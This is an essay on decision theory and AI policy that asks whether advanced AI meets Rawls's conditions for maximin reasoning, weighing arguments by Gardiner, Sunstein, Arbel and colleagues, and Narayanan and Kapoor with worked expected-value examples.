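# Does advanced AI meet the conditions for maximin reasoning?

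## The maximin rule and Rawls's three conditions

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when their outcomes are uncertain. It tells the chooser to compare the worst possible outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is best. The name shortens the Latin *maximum minimorum*, the largest of the minima. The rule comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, but much of its fame outside that field is due to the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Writers on the environment and new technology later adopted it because it appears to give a reason to avoid a danger even when nobody knows how likely the danger is.

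Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for maximin reasoning. The term covers systems that match or exceed human experts across most cognitive work, including superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some people fear that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If maximin is the right rule here, they can argue for stopping AI development without first settling how probable the catastrophe is. But Rawls thought maximin was a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty, and he set out three conditions that make it reasonable. The argument for stopping therefore depends on whether advanced AI meets those conditions.

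Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) illustrates the rule with two gambles. Option A leads to either $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Getting shot is worse than a slap, so maximin favors B, and most people would agree. Now suppose that the bad result on either option has a one in ten million chance of happening. Option A starts to look better, but maximin still favors B because the rule does not use probabilities.

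A milder case, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, has one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is one unit better. If each option has a 99% chance of its better result, the second is worth 14.9 on average and the first 6.99. Choosing the first therefore looks timid, unless an important threshold lies between 5 and 6, as it would if a person needed six units to stay alive.

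### What each condition requires

Rawls calls this kind of averaging the most natural rule. The chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, or expected value. Maximin leaves out most of what goes into that total, and each of Rawls's three conditions gives a reason for leaving something out.

The probability condition requires some reason for sharply discounting estimates of likelihoods. Rawls's reason is that knowledge of likelihoods is impossible, or "at best extremely insecure". He adds that distrust of such calculations is more reasonable when the decision is a fundamental one that the chooser has to justify to other people. Having only a rough estimate is not enough to meet the condition, but a chooser with a little evidence might still meet it if that evidence is too weak to support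 the decision.

Under the gains condition, the chooser must care "very little, if anything" for what he could gain above the assured minimum, which is the worst result he can get by following maximin. The minimum must therefore be tolerable, since nobody is indifferent to improving on a miserable one. Under the outcomes condition, the options that maximin rejects must have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

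Rawls took the three conditions from the economist William Fellner. He says that they work most effectively in combination, and that the model case for maximin is one where all three hold to the highest degree. The conditions are therefore matters of degree, and meeting one strongly does not make up for failing another. Even when the worst case is terrible, if we have reliable probabilities we should use them to calculate which option is best. And if the possible gains are enormous, we need to judge whether they justify the risk, which maximin does not let us do.

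Rawls had in mind a choice that he had designed himself. In what he calls the original position, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will occupy in it. The veil meets the probability condition by removing all knowledge of likelihoods. Rawls argues that his own two principles of justice (equal basic liberties, and limits on inequality that favour the worst off) guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so the parties have little reason to try for more. He also argues that rival principles might permit institutions the parties would find intolerable, such as serfdom. In a policy question, nobody can stipulate these conditions, so someone has to show that the probabilities are missing and that the gains are small.

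Economists also use "maximin" for a standard of fairness by which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that this standard and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The argument about AI uses the rule for choice, not the standard of fairness, and a person can accept Rawls's account of when maximin is sensible while rejecting his theory of justice.

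### From a rule of choice to a precautionary principle

Gardiner applied the three conditions to environmental policy. Precautionary principles call for action against a possible harm before there is proof of it. Critics had called them vague and extreme, and he proposed that one defensible core is maximin restricted to cases where Rawls's conditions hold. He thought climate change was such a case because the complexity of the climate makes the probabilities unreliable, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions, though it is large. He also required that the outcomes considered be realistic, because otherwise anyone could defeat any proposal by imagining a sufficiently horrible result.

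Other philosophers impose the same requirement under other names. Hopster lists Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Carter and Peterson's "de minimis requirement", named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The requirement is compatible with the probability condition if, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Resnik arguing, plausibility differs from probability. A threat is plausible when there are scientific arguments for it, which might rest on coherence with what is already known, on analogy or on precedent. Evidence can then establish that a danger is credible without establishing how likely it is. A demonstration that an advanced AI system can behave dangerously may therefore meet the realism requirement while leaving the probability of catastrophe as uncertain as before.

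In a reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) denies that precaution has a core of this kind. Thalos's examples come from navigation, where precaution consists of many separate practices suited to different stages of a problem, and no single decision rule captures them all. If that is right, there is still plenty of room for caution when a maximin argument fails. Resnik's own principle, for example, requires only reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and cost-effectiveness is one of its criteria for reasonableness. A testing requirement or a staged release could satisfy that principle when a ban would not.

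### What the gains condition does

People tend to skip the gains condition when they state the argument quickly, but a small table shows how much the argument depends on it. Suppose a society can either pause the development of advanced AI or build it. The numbers measure how good the results are, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 40 | 30 |
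| Build | 45 | −1,000 |

The worst result of pausing is 30 and the worst result of building is −1,000, so maximin favours pausing. The advice looks sensible because pausing guarantees at least 30, which is decent. Building could add at most 15 to that minimum, and it could lose more than a thousand.

If the 45 becomes 5,000 and everything else stays the same, the two worst results don't change, so maximin still favours the pause. But unless the chooser is very unusual, he will now care a good deal about gains above 30, so by Rawls's own account he should not use the rule.

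Expected values make the difference clearer. Let *p* be the probability of the unfavourable case. In the first table, pausing is worth 40 − 10*p* and building is worth 45 − 1,045*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.5%, which is the break-even risk, and pausing is better at any higher probability. If 5,000 replaces 45 in the table, building is worth 5,000 − 6,000*p* and the break-even risk rises to about 83%. In the first case, a chooser who ignores probabilities gives up almost no expected value, since even a very small chance of disaster is enough to justify pausing. In the second case, a chooser who follows maximin pauses even though building has the higher expected value at any probability below about 83%.

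Rawls gave his own example of this difficulty. Take any whole number *n*. One option yields 0 or *n*, and the other yields 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than 0. When *n* is 2 that may be reasonable, but when *n* is a million the chooser gives up a chance at a million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls grants that at some point, as *n* grows, the choice becomes irrational. He was answering a parallel objection to his principle of justice, and he replied that such extremes cannot arise there because other parts of his theory restrict what is feasible. No comparable restriction limits what advanced AI might yield, so answering the objection in that case requires evidence about the size of the gains.

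Unlike maximin, a rule called minimax regret gives a different recommendation after the change in the table. The rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible, where regret is the gap between what a chooser gets and the best he could have got in the same circumstances. In the first table, the largest regret is 5 from pausing and 1,030 from building, so the rule favours pausing. With 5,000 in the table, the largest regret from pausing is 4,960, so the rule favours building. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Sven Ove Hansson defends maximin because he holds that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a lack of probabilities is not enough to justify choosing maximin.

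Jonathan Aldred's reading of the gains condition might save the maximin argument even with the larger number. On his reading, the chooser does not care about gains in the sense that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone who thinks of extinction this way will say that −1,000 was the wrong entry, because extinction does not belong on the same scale as 5,000 units of anything. But the gains condition then adds very little to the other conditions, since a bad enough outcome would satisfy it whatever the gains were. This reading also doesn't explain why people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. The argument then depends on whether extinction differs in kind, or only in number, from the deaths that those people risk.

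### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and bounded uncertainty

Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each, as at a roulette table. Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, is the situation in which the chooser knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them at all. In between lies bounded uncertainty, where the chooser knows only that a probability falls within some range, say between 1% and 20%. A very narrow range is close to risk, and a range from just above zero to just below certainty is close to Knightian uncertainty. (There is also ignorance, in which the chooser cannot even list the outcomes.)

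Rawls's probability condition fits Knightian uncertainty best. It fits bounded uncertainty less well, because a range of probabilities may be enough to settle a decision without any special rule. Suppose the risk in the table is between 1% and 20%. If the best result of building is worth 45, the whole range lies above the break-even risk of 0.5%, so pausing has the higher expected value throughout. If the best result is worth 5,000, the break-even risk is 83%, and building has the higher expected value throughout. In both cases the chooser can decide without maximin and without knowing where in the range the true probability lies. Maximin could matter only if the break-even risk falls inside the range, so that some of the admissible probabilities favour building and others favour pausing. Someone who wants to use maximin for AI therefore has to show that the estimates are imprecise enough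 to leave the choice open.

Some reasons for giving special attention to bad outcomes do not depend on missing probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two foundations for worst-case reasoning. One is ambiguity aversion, on which people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide pessimistically, as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, on which people should give more weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are sharp. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and shows how either can support giving the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. If we had reliable probabilities for AI, Rawls's first condition would fail, but a risk-avoidance argument for caution would still be available. Unlike maximin, that argument would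 have to take the size of the gains into account.

### Irreversibility, and which choice is under test

Rawls's conditions do not include irreversibility. It would not help the parties in the original position choose between principles, because their agreement is permanent whichever principles they pick. Policy choices differ in how far they can be undone. A government can repeal a rule that is too strict, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on environment and development, accordingly refers to "serious or irreversible damage" in its passage on precaution, and Resnik counts reversibility towards the seriousness of a threat. A permanent loss takes away the chance to choose again, which is a reason to keep a choice open until more is known. Economists call this reason option value. Irreversibility is best understood as strengthening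 the outcomes condition, since an outcome that nobody can undo is harder to accept than an equally severe one that can be undone. It does not help show that probabilities are missing or that gains are small.

All these conditions apply to a choice between particular options, and "stopping AI" can mean either a pause, which is a halt or slowdown meant to end, or a ban, which has no set end. If either one applies only to advanced AI and leaves existing systems in use, the only benefits forgone are those that advanced AI would have added.

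A society could build advanced AI now, pause for five years and then build it, or ban it permanently. The pause does well on the gains condition because it only delays the benefits, although people who die in the meantime never receive them. But its worst outcome may be the same catastrophe five years later. If so, maximin hardly distinguishes the pause from building now, unless the society uses the five years to remove the danger or agrees to resume only once it has done so. A permanent ban that everyone obeys rules out the catastrophe, so maximin clearly favours it. But the ban also gives up everything that advanced AI could have contributed, which makes the gains condition far harder to satisfy.

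The table also assumes that everyone obeys a decision to stop. Rawls explains maximin for a case that is not a game of strategy, meaning that the circumstances do not depend on what the chooser decides. AI developers, however, watch one another, so one developer's decision can affect what the others do. If one country stops and another carries on, the first gives up its share of the gains and can still suffer the catastrophe, so its assured minimum is much lower than the 30 in the table. A short pause by one country, a long pause under a treaty and a permanent worldwide ban are therefore different choices, and Rawls's conditions may hold for one and fail for the others.

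## The published argument that AI meets the conditions

Three American law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is "precisely the type of technology" that calls for a maximin strategy. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from research and training onwards, as well as particular uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Much of their case concerns existing harms, such as discrimination and fraud, and the difficulty of controlling a general-purpose system once people have copied it. Their argument for maximin is separate and concerns the worst cases.

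The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict AI's future harms or its future benefits with certainty, and some of this uncertainty is irreducible.
2. AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophic harm, up to and including human extinction, according to hundreds of experts in the field.
3. When a technology is this uncertain and could be catastrophic, regulators may reasonably choose the policy with the best worst outcome. They should act against plausible worst cases now, because the uncertainty could take decades to clear.

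The premise about prediction corresponds to Rawls's probability condition, and the premise about catastrophe to his outcomes condition. The word "plausible" matches Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic. But nothing in the argument corresponds to the gains condition. Arbel and colleagues cite Rawls's pages on maximin in a footnote, but they never claim that society cares little about what AI could add. That claim would be hard for them to make, because they also say that AI may bring "enormous potential benefits". They list earlier diagnosis of disease, personalised teaching, better crop yields and better prediction of disasters, and add that for highly capable systems the list is not ambitious enough.

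There is also some tension between the first two premises. Arbel and colleagues rely on experts who think the risk is substantial to show that the danger deserves attention, but their case for maximin requires the probability to be unknown. The premises are compatible if the experts' warnings establish only that a catastrophe is plausible. But "substantial" is already a rough judgement of likelihood. If it means, say, more than one chance in a hundred, the uncertainty is bounded and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits might be enough to decide what to do.

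They think such a comparison favours regulation. They liken AI to nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, useful technologies that nobody may pursue without oversight, and say that even an optimist about AI has ample reason to support regulation. So their policy could still be justified even if the maximin argument fails.

### Replies about the lost benefits

Arbel and colleagues offer four replies to people who would object to giving up AI's benefits. One is that many of the benefits come with harms. Economic growth from AI would bring unemployment and inequality, and more efficient prediction would bring discrimination and invasions of privacy. This is a reason to subtract the harms from the benefits, but it doesn't show that the net benefits are small. Some of the benefits they list, such as earlier diagnosis of disease, have no obvious harm of comparable size. A government could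 also tax the people who gain from economic growth to compensate those who lose their jobs.

They add that regulation need not be a ban, and say they do not want to ban AI research and development. Precaution then requires giving up less, but the connection with maximin is also weaker. If a licensing system reduces the chance of catastrophe without eliminating it, the worst outcome is the same with or without licensing, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

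Maximin overlooks the benefit of making a disaster less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unregulated AI development yields 5,000 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly, with a 10% chance of going badly. Licensing reduces the good result to 4,800 and the chance of disaster to 2%. Licensing is worth having because it raises the expected value from 4,400 to 4,684, but maximin can't recommend it because −1,000 is still possible. Maximin would recommend a ban if a ban could reliably exclude the disaster. Most of what Arbel and colleagues propose resembles licensing, since regulators would approve systems before release and developers would have to invest in safety research. Maximin fits better with their suggestion that governments might prohibit especially dangerous projects, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

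Another reply is that strong AI might help to stop an asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic that threatened humanity with extinction. If a society without advanced AI could be wiped out by a pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped, then extinction is also the worst outcome of precaution, and maximin gives no reason to prefer precaution. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could relax the rules until the threat had passed. A critic might say that this would come too late, since the technology takes time to develop. Arbel and colleagues respond that a marginal gain in preparedness against uncertain risks cannot justify leaving AI unregulated. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how likely the threats are and how much AI would help. Someone who applies maximin to AI because the probabilities of its outcomes are unknown cannot dismiss other routes to extinction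 because they are uncertain.

Their most openly moral reply is that there is a prima facie duty to err on the side of caution, meaning a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. They argue that this could require the safer route even if a miraculous future were more likely than extinction. Extinction would kill billions of people. It would also end the human story in which people's lives have much of their lasting significance, and prevent whatever good humanity might later do. (They also say that future generations could still choose to speed up.)

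This is a strong case for the outcomes condition, since it is hard to think of a less acceptable outcome than extinction, but it doesn't support the gains condition. A prima facie duty has to be weighed against opposing considerations, which here include the benefits of AI. If extinction is terrible partly because of the good that humanity might still do, the chooser also has a reason to care how much good humanity does if it survives. That conflicts with the requirement that he care very little about gains above the assured minimum.

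### Giving up enormous gains

Arbel and colleagues' most important reply here is that maximin is often appropriate for preventing large catastrophes "even at the expense of preventing massive gains", and that avoiding extinction may be justified even if it means giving up enormous benefits. Rawls, however, made indifference to further gains one of the conditions that make maximin reasonable. Arbel and colleagues keep the rule but drop that condition, so they need another justification for the rule.

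The first reason Arbel and colleagues give is that human existence is already extremely valuable, and the second is that people will probably go on innovating without super-capable AI. The value of human existence makes extinction worse, which again supports the outcomes condition. It also suggests that the assured minimum is tolerable, but that is only part of what Rawls requires. The second reason is more helpful because it bears directly on the size of the gains. If people could develop the same medicines without advanced AI, only somewhat later, they would lose much less from a ban than it appears. The size of the loss depends a good deal on whether the delay would be ten years or two hundred, and Arbel and colleagues give no estimate.

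They might instead hold that no gain could outweigh extinction, as on Aldred's reading of Rawls. They describe extinction as a harm far greater than the sum of the deaths in it. But if no benefit could justify even a small plausible risk of extinction, they should call for a ban on any AI development that carries one. Their willingness to license AI suggests that they accept some trade-off between risk and benefit, and maximin provides no way to make it.

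For the claim about massive gains, Arbel and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written about precaution for two decades. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) is less encouraging than the citation suggests. He thinks the rule is generally bad for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he names four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either very bad and not improbable, or improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still large. Maximin adds little in these situations because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also recommend eliminating the worst case. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extremely bad outcomes are more probable than one would normally expect. Sunstein warns that these two are difficult when removing the danger would also remove very large gains. Arbel and colleagues'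 reply addresses that kind of case.

Sunstein's earlier work gives Arbel and colleagues more support. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and said that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin. Arbel and colleagues quote this principle, as do Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Druzin and colleagues combine the precautionary principle with the right to life in human rights treaties to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Under the strongest version of the precautionary principle they discuss, developers would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that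 this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

Druzin and colleagues address the same objection about benefits, citing John McGinnis's argument that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk. They answer that international law calls for precautions to be cost-effective, which is different from requiring them to pass a cost-benefit test. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. On their reading, Sunstein himself requires only cost-effectiveness when a risk is catastrophic and its probability is unknown.

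The distinction is real, but it leaves out the question the gains condition is meant to answer. Suppose the only two ways to rule out an AI catastrophe are a ban that costs 4,000 and one that costs 5,000. The cheaper ban is cost-effective, but it might still not be worth 4,000. The law may oblige states to pay anyway, but that would be a legal ground for precaution and would not show that AI satisfies Rawls's conditions.

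### When precaution is cheap and when it is costly

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, addresses the gains condition and considers the objection that maximin is trivial when Rawls's conditions hold. According to this objection, nobody needs a special theory of choice to see that a society should pay a dollar if that would remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. The same is true if two options have the same best outcome and one has a far better worst outcome. People should choose that one, at least when they know nothing about the probabilities.

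Disputed policies rarely meet the gains condition so easily. Sunstein rejects Gardiner's claim that climate change meets it. If countries followed maximin on climate change, he says, energy would almost certainly become much more expensive, which would probably increase unemployment and poverty significantly. A government cannot reasonably care very little about those harms. He makes the same point about AI, arguing that if we eliminate its worst cases, we also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

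Sunstein does not estimate these gains, so someone who expects little from advanced AI could reject this assertion. But the person who wants to use maximin has to show that the gains are small.

Sunstein also warns about applying the rule to particular technologies. Gardiner used genetically modified crops as an example, and the political theorist Jon Elster used nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and he notes that strict rules on genetically modified food might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. These cases don't show whether AI is dangerous, but they suggest that a technology can look like a good case for maximin partly because its critics have underestimated what people would lose without it.

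Maximin is therefore unnecessary when precaution sacrifices almost nothing, and Rawls's justification for it does not apply when precaution sacrifices a great deal. In the second case, a defender of maximin has to say that the gains condition is too strict and replace it. Some writers say this about environmental policy, but Sunstein thinks the claim is far from obviously right.

This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a precaution can cost something between a dollar and a fortune, and Rawls's conditions can be met to different degrees. Maximin could be useful in deciding whether to take a precaution that required a noticeable but bearable sacrifice. A short pause that reliably led to a way of controlling advanced AI might be one.

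### The charge of infinite risk aversion

Economists also objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin. Suppose a person has an even chance of getting 100 or 1. Someone neutral about risk values this gamble at its average, 50.5, and a risk-averse person values it at less. If a person's utility from an amount *x* is −1/*x*, a standard way of modelling considerable risk aversion, the gamble is worth only about 2 to them. As risk aversion increases without limit, the value falls to 1, the worst result. An infinitely risk-averse person would value the gamble at 1 even if the chance of the worst result were one in a million.

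Sunstein's version of the objection has two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin absurdly favours the second option because its worst outcome is slightly better than the first option's.

Sunstein nevertheless rejects the objection, because it depends on the probabilities. He defends maximin for Knightian uncertainty, where the chooser has no idea whether the chance of the terrible outcome is one in a million or nine in ten. Someone who avoids that outcome then hasn't shown that he would also avoid it if he knew its chance was one in a million. The critic might insist that every choice reveals some probability in the chooser's mind. That denies that Knightian uncertainty exists, and Sunstein thinks it does, though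 rarely in its pure form.

He concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If we know only that the probability of a truly terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require regulators to eliminate the risk whatever the cost, which again looks like extreme risk aversion. His defence of the rule therefore doesn't help someone who thinks the risk from AI is between, say, 5% and 10%, though that person can argue for caution from the range itself.

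### How bad is the worst case, and what does avoiding it cost?

Defeating the objection shows only that maximin isn't absurd. Sunstein says regulators deciding whether to follow it should ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by choosing maximin. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and the other has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin favours the first, but whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers represent. If 15 is much better than 10 and people would hardly notice the difference between −5 and −6, there is little reason to follow maximin. The rule is much more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

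Calculating the break-even risk, which Sunstein does not do, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, and assume it is the same for both options. The first option is worth 10 − 15*p* and the second is worth 15 − 21*p*, so the second is better unless *p* is above about 83%. Now suppose the fatal outcome should have been scored −1,000 instead of −6. The second option is then worth 15 − 1,015*p*, and the first is better whenever *p* is above 0.5%.

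To reason this way, the regulator must say how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse. Sunstein accepts that this is not always possible. He mentions how hard it is to compare the losses from a pandemic with the huge cost of controlling it. Extinction is surely harder to measure than either.

Sunstein's questions can also count against precaution. Suppose a technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits compared with a ban, and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin favours the ban, but he would reject it if the $10 million loss is not a big deal. When two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a vastly better upside, he would even use maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

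Advanced AI is a difficult case for maximin because extinction is far worse than an ordinary future without advanced AI, but avoiding that risk could mean giving up extraordinary benefits. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the gains from the two options are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely significant losses. By his own description of AI's benefits, eliminating its worst cases fails the last two conditions.

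The losses also add up when there is more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and many others that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. All of them are expensive to eliminate. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first group, or even on a single hazard in it, and have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely to occur. Anyone who applies maximin to AI therefore needs to explain what happens when the same reasoning is applied to pandemics, terrorism and other technologies.

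Sunstein still thinks it is reasonable for governments to take strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He names AI as an example, along with pandemics and climate change. He accepts that such measures may turn out to be excessive ("well, so be it") but says they will help people sleep better at night.

This standard is looser than maximin because a protective measure can be strong without eliminating the worst case. It would allow the licensing system that maximin could not recommend, but it gives little guidance on how strong the measures should be. Sunstein says the hardest cases require a judgement that decision theory cannot supply, and he calls his concluding paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

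## Are the probabilities missing or only disputed?

Sunstein defends maximin only where probabilities are unavailable, and Rawls's probability condition restricts the rule in much the same way. People often say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unavailable, but they can mean quite different things:

1. There are no frequencies. Nobody has a record of similar events from which to calculate how often this one happens.
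2. No credence is justified. A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something will happen, expressed as a probability. Anyone can state a credence about AI catastrophe, but the evidence does not support one figure over another.
3. Experts disagree. They have credences, some of which may be well supported, but the figures are far apart.

The lack of frequencies is the easiest of these to establish. A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers have crashed, but there is no set of similar events for human extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any figure calculated from those deaths would also describe current systems, while people fear future ones.

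But a probability can be reliable without frequencies if a good enough theory supports it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and he knows everything that matters except which one. So the lack of frequencies satisfies the probability condition only if theory and judgement also fail to supply a usable figure.

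The condition is met if no credence is justified. On Rawls's wording, it is also met if a credence has some support, but too little to justify relying on it for a decision of this size.

Disagreement alone does not satisfy the condition. If one expert says 2% and another says 10%, one of them may have better evidence, or both figures may favour the same policy. Disagreement helps the maximin argument if it is a sign that nobody has good grounds for a figure, or if the figures favour different policies and nobody can tell which is right.

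### Can a policymaker avoid having a probability?

Some economists deny that credences are ever missing. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of a terrorist attack on the New York subway. People may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of an attack tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, and they would surely refuse if they thought the chance was more than negligible.

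According to the Dutch book argument, it is even irrational not to have credences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. He is acting as if the two probabilities were 30% and 80%, which add up to more than 100%. If he buys both tickets, he spends $110 and gets back $100 whether or not there is a catastrophe. To avoid losses like this, he must have probabilities and keep them consistent.

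The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet. Phillips-Robins grants that many people find this far-fetched, and that the natural response to a stranger offering bets on outlandish events is to decline to bet. But he thinks policymakers cannot decline, because doing nothing about AI is also a policy, and society will be worse off if it is the wrong one. He concludes that "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can give numerical probabilities, is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking.

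A government has to choose, but its choice doesn't reveal a precise credence. Suppose the break-even risk is 10% and the government lets AI development continue. An observer can infer that it is acting as if the risk were below 10%, but can't tell whether it believes the risk is 9% or one in a billion. If the government follows a rule that doesn't use probabilities, the observer can't even infer that it believes the risk is below 10%. Similarly, a government that stopped AI development because of maximin would look as if it believed the risk was above 10%, when it might have no view about the probability.

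Even when we can find out a person's credence, we may have no reason to act on it. The political theorist Jon Elster says one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubts that anyone would act on the number. Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labradors. One could infer probabilities from their choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face genuine uncertainty. In another of his examples, a person draws from an urn of 250 balls, winning $1,000 for a blue ball and losing $1,000 for a green one. If she knows nothing about the proportions, we can learn nothing about the urn's contents from her decision to draw.

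Sunstein then asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. People who base probabilities on observed frequencies can't answer. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can give a number, but he asks what they could base it on, implying that they have no good answer. It is indeed hard to say what evidence would make 20% right and 40% wrong. But a government may not have to choose between these numbers. If the break-even risk is 0.5%, stopping is the better choice at all four probabilities.

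Phillips-Robins replies to Elster that people do reason badly about probabilities, but the same biases affect the intuitions behind the precautionary principle, so the remedy is to make better estimates. This is good advice when estimates can be checked against outcomes, but it is less helpful for an event that can happen only once and may leave no survivors to check them.

Even if Elster is right, that isn't enough to recommend maximin. Phillips-Robins discusses the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who agree that some probabilities are worthless even though we can get people to state them. They conclude that in such cases maximin and maximax are "equally rational", and that the choice between them is arbitrary. A defender of maximin has to use the gains and outcomes conditions to justify choosing it over maximax.

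### The same uncertainty, opposite conclusions

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed argument that no credence about human extinction from AI is good enough for public policy. They contrast AI with asteroids, an extinction risk that people can estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, forecasters have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory does not help much either. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is tenuous and has no bearing on loss of control.

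This leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from experienced forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to trust, because a record can't show who is good at estimating very small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This is hard to detect from his record, because he is wrong only about rare events and each mistake hardly changes his score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion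 on another. One of these rules also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has an incentive to err on the high side.

This is good evidence that nobody can use track records to tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk. It is less relevant to a dispute between 5% and 50%, where the difficulty is that forecasters' track records come from events quite unlike extinction.

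Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They rely on a principle of political legitimacy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions.

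In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, who wrote the earlier article on maximin with Arbel and Lin, agrees that the risk is uncertain but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines that government scientists warn an agency about a new technology. They can't quantify the danger precisely, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson argues that it would be odd for the agency to do nothing until someone produced a more precise estimate. He adds that the principle of legitimacy, taken seriously, would invalidate a great deal of existing law. He considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin.

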